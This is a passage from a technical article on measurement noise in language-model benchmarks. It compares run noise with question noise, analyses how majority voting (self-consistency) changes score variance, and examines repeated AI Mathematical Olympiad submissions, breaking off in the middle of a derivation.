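Wang measured run noise and question noise for all pairs of models with similar scores on many benchmarks, using millions of graded answers from public leaderboards and controlled experiments. Run noise was usually larger in these paired comparisons.

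The clearest case is MATH500, for which Wang had about 1,000 answers per question from each model. Question noise typically had less than half the standard deviation of run noise. Averaging over unlimited runs would therefore typically more than halve the standard error of the difference between two models' scores.

The gain was larger on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software issues from the previous section, when Wang compared two training runs that began from the same saved model. Question noise was about a sixth of run noise. At that ratio, averaging 36 runs would cut the standard error to about a quarter. With one answer per question, one model led the other by 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual significance threshold of 1.96. When Wang averaged the results over five consecutive saved versions of each model, the lead rose to 3.5 standard errors. The public leaderboard for the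 same benchmark has one answer per issue, so run noise and question noise cannot be separated there.

In paired differences on CRUXEval, a test of how well models understand short programs, run noise was larger than question noise at temperature 0.8 but smaller at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. This resembles Miller's example, in which setting the temperature to zero turned run noise into question noise without reducing the total.

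The total noise was also easy to predict. The standard error of a paired difference was close to that of one model's score, $\sqrt{m(1-m)/N}$. Wang explains this by modelling the $p_i$ with a beta distribution, which fits their spread well. With the parameters Wang uses, m and 1 − m, exactly half of a single model's variance is run noise and the other half comes from the questions. If the same questions are hard for two models, subtracting their scores cancels the question variance and adds the two run variances, which together equal the variance of one model's score. The rule works less well on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU when models score close to chance.

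Wang works out what this means for HumanEval, with its 164 problems, when the models score about 50%:

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 points | 12 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

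Pairing or repetition alone removes about a third of the standard error. Together they remove two thirds or more, because each reduces a source of error that the other doesn't.

Miller also calculates how repetition affects the smallest true difference that a paired comparison would detect 80% of the time. With 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers it from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Miller uses 1/9 as the question variance of the difference, but the stated assumptions (two variances of 1/12 and a correlation of 0.5) give 1/12. Correcting this changes the figures to 12.9 and 6.8 points, so repetition helps slightly more than Miller reports.

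### Why the two studies agree

Zhou and colleagues find that repetition can do little, while Wang finds that it can do a great deal. The main reason is that Zhou and colleagues' ceiling applies to one model's score and Wang's result applies to the difference between two. Wang's published data include both quantities for two software benchmarks. The figures are standard errors in points, based on 150 models for each benchmark:

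| Benchmark | Quantity | One run | Question noise alone | Most that repetition can remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | One model's score | 2.2 | 1.8 | 18% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Paired difference | 1.9 | 0.22 | 88% |
| SWE-bench Pro | One model's score | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Paired difference | 1.5 | 0.25 | 83% |

For a single model's score, the limits of 18% and 19% fall within the range of 2% to 23% that Zhou and colleagues found, so the two studies agree when they measure the same thing.

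A small example shows how the same runs can be nearly useless for one purpose and decisive for another. Model A has the chances from the earlier set of 50 questions: 0.95 on 20 of them, 0.10 on another 20 and 0.50 on the last ten. Model B is identical except that its chance on those last ten is 0.70. Its true average is 56%, against 52% for A. The table gives standard deviations in points:

| Quantity | 1 run | 5 runs | 25 runs | Unlimited runs |
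|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's score, if only these 50 questions matter | 4.6 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| A's score, as a measure of performance on all such questions | 7.1 | 5.8 | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| B's lead, same questions for both | 6.5 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| B's lead, different questions for each | 10.0 | 8.2 | 7.8 | 7.7 |

Going from one run to 25 only slightly improves an estimate of how well A does on questions of this kind. The standard deviation falls from 7.1 to 5.5 points, and almost all of what remains comes from having only 50 questions. The extra runs help much more when comparing A with B on the same questions. After one run of each model, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 6.5 points, which is larger than B's true lead of 4, and A will come out ahead in roughly one comparison out of four. After 25 runs of each, the lead is more than twice the standard deviation,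 and A will come out ahead in about one comparison out of a hundred. If the models answer different questions, the lead stays well below the standard deviation even with unlimited runs.

Repeated runs help so much here because A and B have the same chances on 40 of the 50 questions. Two saved versions of one model in training are similar in this way, but models from different companies may have quite different strengths. In Zhou and colleagues' ranking, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 53.3% and the next model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 48.7%. Based on their variance estimates, the run noise in this 4.6-point difference has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points after five runs. The difference is three times that, so Claude is very probably better on these 99 problems. The bootstrap still left the pair unresolved, so most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of problems, which more runs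 would not change.

Temperature also accounts for part of the contrast. Wang found run noise to be the larger part of paired differences mostly at temperatures between 0.7 and 1, but it was the smaller part in the CRUXEval results at 0.2. Wang's beta curve corresponds to an intraclass correlation of 0.5, so repetition could at most halve the variance of one model's score. At temperature 0.3, all 14 models in Zhou and colleagues' summary had a higher correlation, so repetition would reduce their variance by less than half.

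Wang's estimate of question noise for the two software benchmarks may also be too low. Many SWE-bench issues come from the same software projects, but Wang's calculation treats them as independent. Accounting for this grouping would widen the intervals, and repeating the runs would then remove a smaller share of the error.

### Estimating the two parts from a few runs

A single run gives the total variance but not how much comes from the run and how much from the questions. To separate the two, an evaluator needs at least two answers per question. The evaluator can then estimate run noise by calculating the variance of the answers to each question and averaging over the questions. This is much more accurate than calculating the standard deviation of the overall scores, which uses only five numbers when there are five runs. In a simulation by Wang with 100 questions and five runs, the estimates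 from overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the question-level estimates.

Estimates of question noise need a correction. Two models with the same chance of answering each question correctly will still have somewhat different averages over five answers, and an uncorrected calculation counts this random variation as a real difference between questions. Subtracting the run variance divided by the number of answers corrects for this. Without this correction, Wang's estimates for paired differences on MATH500 were off by about 70% even with 2,000 resampled questions, because the bias does not shrink as the number of questions grows.

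Two or three runs are enough to estimate roughly how much of the uncertainty comes from the run and how much from the questions. When Zhou and colleagues estimated the ceiling from two runs on half of their problems and checked it on the other half, the typical error was about 0.25. That is large next to a median ceiling of 1.34, but the estimate is still accurate enough for an evaluator to see that a hundred more runs would add little. Whether the money is better spent on new questions also depends on what they cost.

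Small benchmarks, such as a year's 30 AIME problems, are also a problem because the usual intervals of 1.96 standard errors on either side rely on a normal approximation. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this approximation works for benchmarks with thousands of questions but gives inadequate error bars for those with fewer than a few hundred.

The split also assumes that repeated answers to one question are independent. *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek) reports that repeated evaluations often vary more than binomial sampling predicts, especially with agents. Its basic model gives each system one ability and each task one difficulty, and allowing for extra variation improved the fit on both AIME 2025 and Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents. Shared faults such as a slow server could cause the extra variation, but so could tasks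 that suit one system more than another, which a single difficulty value cannot represent. In the second case, the extra variation would be question noise in a paired comparison, and rerunning the benchmark would not reduce it.

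## What should majority voting do to the variance, in theory?

Averaging over many runs measures a system more precisely without changing it. Majority voting changes the system, because it uses the extra samples to choose each answer. A five-vote system takes five samples per question in every run and still produces one score per run. Those scores have their own average and run-to-run variance.

### The voting algorithm

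Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced majority voting over sampled solutions under the name self-consistency. The method has three steps:

1. Prompt the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. For arithmetic, the prompt contained eight worked examples.
2. Sample several solutions independently. The main experiments used 40 per question, at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7 depending on the model.
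3. Extract the final answer from each solution, ignore the reasoning and return the answer that occurs most often.

If $a_1,\ldots,a_k$ are the final answers of the k solutions, the system returns

$$\hat a=\arg\max_a\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbb{1}(a_i=a),$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}(a_i=a)$ is 1 if solution i ends in the answer a and 0 otherwise. The sum counts the votes for a, and arg max picks the answer with the highest count. The formula leaves ties open, and the calculations below break them at random.

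Majority voting needs no answer key or second model, but software must be able to tell whether two answers are the same. This is easy for numbers and multiple-choice letters but hard for essays.

Majority voting relies on correct solutions agreeing more often than incorrect ones. This is plausible because several valid lines of reasoning may reach the same right answer, while mistakes can produce many different wrong answers. On the grade-school word problems in GSM8K, Google's PaLM-540B scored 56.5% with greedy decoding and 74.4% with 40 votes. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the model's length-adjusted probability for that solution. This scored about the same, 74.1%, because the model assigned similar probabilities to all its solutions, right or wrong.

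### Two possible answers and Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematics of majority votes goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published a theorem about group decisions in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample is independently right with probability p. With an odd number of votes k, the vote is right when more than half of the samples are right. The chance of this is

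$$q=\sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k}\binom{k}{j}p^j(1-p)^{k-j}.$$

If each vote is independently correct with probability p = 0.6, the majority is correct with probability q = 0.648 for three votes and 0.683 for five. Condorcet's theorem states that as the number of votes k grows, q rises towards 1 if p is above one half and falls towards 0 if p is below one half.

To see why, add two more votes to an odd number k. They can change the result only if the first k votes were split by a margin of one and both new votes go to the losing side. A wrong result becomes right if both new votes are right, and a right result becomes wrong if both are wrong. Subtracting the chance of the harmful change from the chance of the helpful one gives

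$$q_{k+2}-q_k=\binom{k}{(k+1)/2}\,[p(1-p)]^{(k+1)/2}\,(2p-1).$$

Every factor except the last is positive when p lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the sign depends only on whether p is above or below one half. Going from one vote to three adds p(1−p)(2p−1), which is 0.048 at p = 0.6.

If a single sample is right with probability p and the vote is right with probability q, a question contributes a variance of p(1−p) without voting and q(1−q) with it. Since p(1−p) equals ¼ − (p−½)², the noise depends only on how far the chance of a right answer is from one half. Voting therefore reduces the noise on a question only when q is further from one half than p. With two possible answers and an odd number of votes, this happens unless p is 0, ½ or 1. At 0 and 1 there is no noise to remove, and at ½ the variance stays at 0.25 however many votes the system takes. The noise also falls on questions that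 the model usually gets wrong, because voting makes it wrong more consistently.

Majority voting improves accuracy slowly when the model is right only slightly more than half the time. If the model is right 52% of the time, it takes about 1,700 votes for the majority to be right 95% of the time.

An even number of votes brings no benefit over the odd number just below it when the system breaks two-way ties fairly. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) shows that four votes are then exactly as accurate as three. The voted variance is also the same, so paying for a fourth sample doesn't reduce it.

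### Voting against averaging

An evaluator with five samples per question can also use them to compute avg@5, which has a fifth of the variance of a single sample. The table compares the two uses of the same five samples when there are two possible answers:

| Chance p that one sample is right | Chance q that the vote is right | Variance, single sample | Variance, five votes | Variance, average of five |
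|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.683 | 0.240 | 0.217 | 0.048 |
| 0.7 | 0.837 | 0.210 | 0.136 | 0.042 |
| 0.8 | 0.942 | 0.160 | 0.055 | 0.032 |
| 0.9 | 0.991 | 0.090 | 0.008 | 0.018 |

Voting removes only a tenth of the variance at p = 0.6 but more than nine tenths at p = 0.9. The two methods have equal variance at about p = 0.85, and voting gives the steadier result above that. The pattern is mirrored for questions the model usually gets wrong, with voting steadier below about p = 0.15.

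With more votes, the break-even point moves closer to one half, because the variance of a vote eventually falls much faster than the variance of an average. At p = 0.6, voting has lower variance than averaging only after more than 200 samples.

Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, criticise self-consistency because its estimation error falls only in proportion to 1/k. That rate applies to estimating the share of samples that give a particular answer, which is an average. But a vote depends only on which answer has the largest share, and once one answer has a clear lead, the chance of misidentifying it shrinks exponentially with k.

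Voting can also change the expected score, whereas averaging five samples leaves it the same as for one sample. Voting replaces p with q, which raises the score on some questions and lowers it on others. For example, at p = 0.3 with two possible answers, the majority of five votes is right only 16% of the time.

The earlier set of 50 questions, with 20 easy, 20 hard and ten at even odds, shows both effects. If each question has two possible answers, the results are:

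| Method | Expected score | Standard deviation between runs, in points |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 52.0% | 4.6 |
| Five votes | 50.3% | 3.3 |
| Average of five samples | 52.0% | 2.0 |
| Unlimited votes | 50.0% | 3.2 |
| Average of unlimited samples | 52.0% | 0 |

Five votes nearly eliminate the noise on the 40 easy and hard questions. They don't change the noise on the ten questions with even odds, so those questions' share of the variance rises from about half to 93%. Further votes therefore reduce the variance very little. Real questions rarely have exactly even odds, but the example shows that the noise in a voting system comes mainly from the few questions on which the vote is still close.

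How much voting can change a score depends on how the model's chance of a correct answer varies across questions, as well as on the average chance. Liu compares two cases with the same single-sample accuracy. If a model has a 60% chance on every question, three votes raise the expected score to 64.8%. If it always gets the same 60% of questions right and the rest wrong, the score stays at 60% and has no run noise even without voting. Drawing two samples per question can distinguish these cases, because the expected share of questions with one right and one wrong answer is exactly twice the average of p(1−p), where p is the chance of a correct answer on a question and p(1−p) is that question's run noise. Liu also proves that, for questions with two possible answers, three votes raise the expected score if these split results are more than twice as common as two wrong answers.

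### Scattered wrong answers can raise the noise first

A competition problem has one right answer and many possible wrong ones, so the right answer can win with far fewer than half the votes. Condorcet's theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that voting reduces the noise here.

Suppose the model is right 30% of the time and never makes the same mistake twice. The vote then behaves as follows:

| Votes | Chance that the vote is right | Variance, voted | Variance, averaged |
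|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 3 | 0.363 | 0.231 | 0.070 |
| 5 | 0.544 | 0.248 | 0.042 |
| 7 | 0.706 | 0.208 | 0.030 |
| 9 | 0.821 | 0.147 | 0.023 |
| 15 | 0.967 | 0.032 | 0.014 |

With five votes, the right answer wins whenever it appears at least twice, which happens 47.2% of the time. If it appears exactly once, which happens 36.0% of the time, all five answers are tied and a random choice picks the right one in a fifth of cases. Overall, the vote picks the right answer 54.4% of the time.

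The noise rises because the chance of a right vote passes through one half, where the variance is largest, as it climbs from 0.3 to nearly 1. With five votes, the variance is close to that peak. It takes seven votes to bring the noise back to about where it started, and 19 to make the vote less noisy than the average score of the same samples. With only two possible answers and the same p of 0.3, five votes would have lowered the variance to 0.136. The effect of voting on the noise therefore depends on how the mistakes are distributed as well as on the chance of a right answer.

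On a benchmark of 30 such questions, a single-sample system would score 30% on average, with a standard deviation of 8.4 points. Five votes would raise the average to 54% and the standard deviation to 9.1 points, almost the maximum possible for 30 independent answers. Fifteen votes would raise the average to 97% and reduce the standard deviation to 3.3 points. Moving from one sample to five could therefore make the score much higher but less repeatable.

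Real models repeat some of their mistakes, so most questions fall between the two extremes. *When More Sampling Hurts* analyses 256 answers from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model, to each of 500 mathematics problems. On a typical problem, the answers were as concentrated as if they were spread evenly over about thirteen values. The model was right more than half of the time on only 20% of the problems, but the majority vote was right on 45%. More than half of the successful votes therefore came from problems on which most samples were wrong and the mistakes were scattered. On such problems, voting over a few samples can increase the noise.

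When p is above one half, the noise cannot rise in this way, because the right answer is certain to be the most common one in the long run. Spreading the mistakes over different wrong answers only makes it easier for the right answer to win the vote.

### How many votes it takes to settle a question

As the number of votes grows, the result settles on the answer that the model gives most often, and the run noise on that question goes to zero. The time this takes depends on the gap between the two most common answers. Call their probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) proves that

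$$\Pr(\text{second answer ties or overtakes the first after }k\text{ votes})\le\left(1-(\sqrt{p_1}-\sqrt{p_2})^2\right)^k.$$

The proof follows the lead of the first answer over the second. Each sample adds 1 to the lead with probability $p_1$, subtracts 1 with probability $p_2$ and otherwise leaves it alone. Let X be this change and D the lead after k votes. For any positive number t, the quantity $e^{-tD}$ is at least 1 whenever D is zero or negative, so the probability of that event cannot exceed the average of $e^{-tD}$. Because the samples are independent, this average is the k-th power of

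$$\mathbb{E}[e^{-tX}]=p_1e^{-t}+p_2e^{t}+1-p_1-p_2.$$

The value of t that makes this smallest satisfies $e^{2t}=p_1/p_2$, and inserting it gives the bound.

If the most common answer has a probability of 80% and the second most common has 10%, eight votes bring the bound below 5%. If the probabilities are 35% and 30%, it takes about 1,550 votes. Most of this difference comes from the gap between the two probabilities, since halving a small gap roughly quadruples the required number of votes. With the most common answer still at 35%, it takes about 360 votes if the second is at 25% and about 70 if it is at 15%.

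The bound guarantees that 1,550 votes are enough, but a normal approximation suggests that about 700 would bring the chance that the leading answer ties or loses below 5%. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a simpler version of the bound, which uses only the gap γ between the two leading answers and the number of possible answers A. Under this version, the chance of failure after k votes is at most $(A-1)e^{-k\gamma^2/2}$. For a leading answer at 35% and a single rival at 30%, it takes about 2,400 votes to guarantee a chance of failure below 5%.

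A question's score keeps varying between runs until there are enough votes for the same answer to win almost every time. If one answer has a 35% share of the samples, another has 30%, and the rest are scattered, the first beats the second only about 73% of the time with 100 votes. If the 30% answer is correct, the variance of the question's score is then about 0.20, barely below the 0.21 for a single sample.

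With several rival answers, the chance that any of them wins is at most the sum of the separate bounds. The theorem also covers questions on which a wrong answer is the most common. On those questions, the chance that the right answer wins shrinks at the same exponential rate, so the vote becomes reliably wrong.

These formulas need the true probabilities, and a small sample tends to make a model look more consistent than it is. *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (Nowak, 2025) analyses questions with two possible answers. The natural way to estimate the chance that a new sample will disagree with the model's more common answer is to take the less common answer's share of the samples seen so far. If the model gives each answer half the time, the true chance is 50%. Two samples will agree half the time, giving an estimate of 0%, and disagree half the time, giving 50%, so the estimate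 averages 25%. With 16 samples, it can still be almost 10 points too low on average.

### Stopping when the vote is clear

A fixed number of votes is wasteful because some questions settle after eight and others need hundreds. A system could instead check the vote after every sample and stop once the lead looks large enough. But each check is another chance to mistake a lucky streak for a real lead, so an ordinary 5% test applied after every sample will give a false alarm much more than 5% of the time. *Best-of-∞* (2025) notes that an error bound for this kind of voting needs one correction for the repeated checks and another for the number of possible answers.

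Anytime-valid stopping rules keep their error guarantee no matter when the system stops. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) presents one that tests whether an answer chosen beforehand is the model's most common. It works like a series of bets, starting with a stake of 1. The rule multiplies the stake by 1+λ each time the chosen answer appears and by 1−λ each time its rival appears, where λ is between 0 and 1. If the chosen answer is no more common than the rival, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 60 is at most one in 60. In practice the rule averages over several values of λ, because the best value depends on the unknown gap between the two answers' frequencies.

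For an overall error of 5%, CITE stops when the stake against the current runner-up has reached 60 and a lower limit on the chosen answer's probability exceeds an upper limit on the probability of any answer that has not yet appeared. The second condition matters because nobody knows in advance which answers a language model might give. The bets and the two limits each have a one-in-60 chance of failing, which adds up to 5%.

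The expected number of samples grows roughly as one over the square of the gap, and Ota and colleagues prove that no rule with the same guarantee can do much better. On a clinical benchmark with Qwen3-30B, where the answers were concentrated, their rule certified the most common answer in at least 98% of cases after an average of about 12 samples. In a simulation meant to resemble the spread of a language model's answers, it certified 93% of cases within 512 samples and took 234 on average. An earlier rule, the Martingale Majority Certificate, certified at most 0.2% of those cases even with 2,048 samples, because it requires stronger evidence than a lead over each rival separately.

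CITE certifies that an answer is the most common, not that it is correct. If a system gave only certified answers, at most 5% of runs would return something other than the most common answer to a given question. But the system would need a policy for questions where it could not certify an answer within its budget, and those questions may differ from run to run.

*BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a rule that can stop sampling early, use the full sample budget and take a majority vote, or decline to answer. On GSM8K, a practical version without a proven error bound used 22.3% fewer samples than a fixed vote of eight but declined 18.8% of the questions. The version with a proven bound needs more samples than the experiment's budget allowed.

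### The effective number of votes

The calculations so far assume the samples are independent. If the samples are correlated, k votes carry less information than k independent ones. The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes that would carry the same amount of information.

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Score each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and suppose that every vote has the same chance p of being right and every pair of votes has the same correlation ρ. As *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out, each of the k votes then has variance p(1−p), and each of the k(k−1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of ρp(1−p). Adding these up and dividing by k² gives

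$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{average})=p(1-p)\,\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}.$$

For independent votes, the variance would be p(1−p) divided by their number. Setting the two expressions equal gives

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

The effective number of votes is k when ρ = 0 and falls to one when ρ = 1, because the votes are then all identical. For any ρ above zero, it cannot exceed 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.1 it is at most ten, even with a million votes.

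Applying the formula correctly depends on what ρ describes. When a model samples several answers to a single question, each draw uses the same prompt and the same probabilities. Whether the first answer is right doesn't affect the second, so ρ is zero.

Answers pooled across questions of unequal difficulty are correlated, and this is the intraclass correlation from the previous section. Suppose a benchmark has two questions, and the model gets one right 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. For a question picked at random, the first answer has a 50% chance of being right. If it is right, the question is probably the easy one, and the chance that a second answer to the same question is also right rises to 82%. The correlation is 0.64, even though the answers to each question are independent.

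For the set of 50 questions, the intraclass correlation is 0.58, so five samples per question give as much information as 1.5 independent samples, and unlimited samples give as much as 1.7. These figures describe how well the samples measure the model's ability on all questions of this kind, not how well a majority vote settles any one question.

*When More Sampling Hurts* measured both correlations on the 500 mathematics problems, using five separate sets of 256 answers per problem. The correlation from differences in difficulty was 0.40, and the correlation between answers to the same problem was 0.0007. For a vote on a single problem, the right value to use in the formula is 0.0007, which makes 64 samples equivalent to 61 independent ones. Using 0.40 instead would give only 2.4.

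Votes on the same question are correlated when they come from different models with similar weaknesses. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) examines nine language models from seven families used as judges. According to *When More Sampling Hurts*, the average correlation between their errors is about 0.39, which makes the nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Samples from a single model can also become correlated. Nowak mentions shared randomness and caching as possible causes, and Liu adds feedback between calls, such as when one call can read another's answer.

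Even with the right ρ, the effective number describes the variance of an average and does not determine how much a vote will gain. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) gives an example in which, with probability ρ, all voters copy a single answer, and otherwise they decide independently. If ρ is 0.1 and each voter is right 60% of the time, 101 votes have an effective number of 9.2. A majority of nine independent voters would be right 73% of the time, but the majority of these 101 is right 94% of the time, because in nine cases out of ten they all decide independently and their majority is almost always right.

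The same correlation can arise in a way that means voting does not help. Suppose that something shared by the samples raises each one's chance of being right to 75.5% in half of all runs and lowers it to 44.5% in the other half. The average is still 60% and the correlation is still 0.1. But a majority of 101 votes is now almost always right in the good runs and usually wrong in the bad ones, so it is right only 57% of the time overall, slightly less often than a single sample.

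## What happened when voting systems were run repeatedly?

In theory, voting can make a benchmark score more or less steady, depending on the mix of questions. Few researchers have tested this directly by running the same model on the same questions many times, both with a single sample per question and with a vote, and comparing the spread of the scores. Much of the evidence comes from a series of mathematics contests in which competitors ran voting systems repeatedly and got a different score each time.

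### The AI Mathematical Olympiad contests

The AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) takes place on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. Competitors submit a program built around an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and Kaggle runs it on 50 problems that the competitors can't see. Every answer is a whole number, which makes votes easy to count. The first contest, in 2024, had one set of 50 problems for the public leaderboard and another for the final ranking. Each answer was given as its remainder after dividing by 1000 (modulo 1000), according to *Data Understanding*, a competitor's notes. The third contest, in 2026, allowed any whole number from 0 to 99,999.

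Programs entered in the AIMO Progress Prize contests have to finish within a time limit. In the first contest, the limit was nine hours on one or two older GPUs, with two submissions a day, according to Hugging Face's *How NuminaMath Won the 1st AIMO Progress Prize*. In the second, competitors waited five hours for each score, according to NVIDIA's *Math Test?*, and NVIDIA's team won by solving 34 of 50 problems. The third also allowed five hours, on a single H100 GPU, or about six minutes per problem.

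The problems arrive in random order, which adds a source of noise that ordinary benchmarks don't have. If several hard problems come early and a program spends too long on them, it has less time for the rest. In the talk *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify*, Nakago (2026), a competitor in the third contest, names time management as a main reason scores varied so much between submissions. Programs had to solve the problems one at a time without knowing what came next, so Nakago suggests giving programs all the problems at the start.

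A shortage of time can affect many problems in a run at once, as a slow server can, and widen the spread of scores between runs. Taking more votes on each problem may make the shortage worse.

### Numina's answer to unstable scores

Numina, a group that develops open models and datasets for mathematics, won the first contest with Hugging Face, solving 29 of the 50 problems. The team began with another competitor's public program but found its scores too variable. It replaced the program with a method called SC-TIR, short for self-consistency with tool-integrated reasoning:

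1. Copy the problem 48 times, to start 48 candidate solutions.
2. Let the model continue each candidate until it has written a complete block of Python code.
3. Run the code and add its output, or its error message, to the candidate.
4. Repeat this for up to four rounds, so that the model can correct its mistakes, and drop any candidate that fails to produce usable output.
5. Take a majority vote over the final answers.

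SC-TIR is majority voting with a filter rather than tree search, because it prunes broken candidates but never branches. Each remaining candidate continues separately, and the method does not replace dropped candidates with copies of better ones.

Hugging Face reports "significantly less variance" with SC-TIR, both on the public leaderboard and in the team's own tests. In one of those tests, the team ran the system on 83 problems from an American school competition with five to ten random seeds, and scores typically varied by around 1–3%. Its models solved 60–65% of these problems. If the answers are independent, a score of 62.5% on 83 problems has a standard deviation of at most 5.3 points. Each problem is worth 1.2 points, so the scores varied by only about one to three problems.

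It is hard to say how much of this stability came from the vote. A single-sample system would also vary by less than 5.3 points, because that maximum assumes every problem is equally hard. If differences in difficulty made up half the binomial variance, as in Wang's beta model, the standard deviation of a single-sample run would be about 3.8 points. Hugging Face gives no single-sample scores for the same model, and it doesn't say whether "1–3%" is a standard deviation or the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Among five to ten runs, that gap is typically two to three times the standard deviation.

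The team was already using majority voting before it adopted SC-TIR. Its early submissions voted over 32 samples and solved at most 8 of the 50 public problems. Between those submissions and the winning one, the team retrained the model, added repeated code execution, dropped broken candidates and raised the number of votes. Fixing the number of candidates and rounds may also have made the time spent on each problem more even. Hugging Face mentions early stopping as a cause of high variance, since it makes the time left for later problems depend on the order of the problems.

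The team found that scores on its small test sets were too noisy for choosing between models, even with 48 votes, so it added two larger sets from the MATH benchmark, with 754 and 721 problems.

### One voting system, run 21 times

*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) reports the scores of repeated submissions to the third contest. The system used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and made eight attempts at each problem at temperature 1.0. The model could write and run Python code during an attempt. If four attempts agreed on an answer greater than 1, the system cancelled the others.

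The vote also gave more weight to attempts in which the model was more certain of its tokens. Uncertainty was measured by entropy, which is low when one token has most of the probability and high when many tokens share it. Each attempt's weight was 1 + 1/(entropy + 0.1), so an attempt with an entropy of 0.1 counted as six votes and one with 0.9 counted as two.

Nitarach lists 21 runs with identical settings, which solved 39.3 problems on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7. But the submission log contains only 18 such runs. The other three scores in the list, 40, 40 and 38, match three submissions that used a mixture of prompts.

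| Problems solved | Runs in the list of 21 | Identical runs in the log |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 2 | 2 |
| 41 | 1 | 1 |
| 40 | 7 | 5 |
| 39 | 7 | 7 |
| 38 | 2 | 1 |
| 37 | 1 | 1 |
| 34 | 1 | 1 |

Leaving those three out hardly changes the result. The remaining 18 runs also average 39.3, with a standard deviation of 1.8 problems, or 3.6 percentage points. An eight-vote system with the same model, prompt and hardware each time still scored from 68% to 84%.

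The binomial formula for a score of 39.3 out of 50 gives a standard deviation of 2.9 problems. The observed 1.8 is lower, but single-sample systems usually fall below the binomial figure too. Nitarach did not run the system with one attempt per problem, so we can't tell from these runs whether voting reduced the spread. If scores follow a normal distribution, the 18 runs are compatible with a true standard deviation from about 1.4 to 2.7.

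The run that scored 34 accounts for half of the variance among the 18 runs. Without it, the standard deviation would be 1.3 problems. Nitarach suggests that competition for shared hardware contributed to the noise but did not measure it. The time rule could also have let bad luck on early problems affect later ones. The system divides the remaining time equally among the remaining problems, so later problems get less time if early ones take more than their share. If the first ten take half their share, each later problem gets about an eighth more time.

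Nitarach also gives a per-attempt accuracy of 69%. This figure can't serve as the missing single-sample baseline because Nitarach inferred it from the voted scores. The calculation assumed that every problem has the same chance p of a correct attempt and that a correct result needs at least five correct attempts out of eight. Nitarach then chose the p that gives an average score of 39.3. The real system needs only four matching answers, and real problems differ in difficulty. If all 50 problems had the same chance, the voted scores would have a standard deviation of 2.9 problems, well above the 1.8 observed.

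### What the noise does to comparisons between settings

The repeated runs are more useful for judging Nitarach's other experiments, most of which consist of one run each. The standard deviation is 1.8, so a single run of a new variant has to differ from the 39.3 average by almost four problems before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A prompt that told the model to start by writing code scored 41, the best of all the variants, but two more runs scored 38 and 34, which brought its average down to 37.7.

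Nitarach concludes that the system did worse as the mix of prompts became more varied. But the three mixtures scored 40, 40 and 38, and the unchanged system varied at least that much between runs. The conclusion that temperature 1.0 is best has the same weakness, since it relies on single runs that scored 38 at 0.5, 40 at 0.8 and 37 at 1.2. Changing the prompts or temperature may change the score by one or two problems, but these runs aren't enough to detect a difference that small.

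Changing the model had a much larger effect. With eight attempts per problem, the smaller gpt-oss-20b scored 35, 28 and 30 in three runs. Its best run scored higher than only one of the larger model's 18 runs.

The smaller model is also the only one that was run repeatedly at more than one vote size. With three attempts per problem, it scored 26, 28 and 31, a standard deviation of 2.5 problems. With eight attempts, the standard deviation was 3.6. The spread was larger with more votes, but three runs at each size are far too few to establish a difference. If the true spreads were equal, chance would produce a ratio at least this large in the same direction about one time in three.

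Adding votes under a fixed time limit can also make each vote weaker. With 32 attempts per problem, gpt-oss-20b scored 26, below its average of 31 with eight. Nitarach attributes the drop to the shorter time available for each attempt. The theory of voting lets k grow while the chance p of a correct sample stays the same, which isn't true here. Nakago expects scores to become somewhat steadier when a system has more computation to share out, and lists faster text generation as the popular way to get it.

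### A correlation estimate that cannot be positive

Nitarach explains the failure of mixed prompts by arguing that the attempts were already negatively correlated, which would leave no correlation for varied prompts to remove. The evidence is an estimate of the correlation for each problem. If v of N attempts are correct and $\hat p=v/N$, the formula is

$$\hat\rho=\frac{\dfrac{v(v-1)}{N(N-1)}-\hat p^{\,2}}{\hat p(1-\hat p)}.$$

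The first term in the numerator is the share of pairs in which both attempts are correct. For independent attempts with a known chance p, this share would be p² on average, so subtracting p² looks like a reasonable way to find extra agreement. The trouble is that $\hat p$ comes from the same N attempts. The numerator simplifies to

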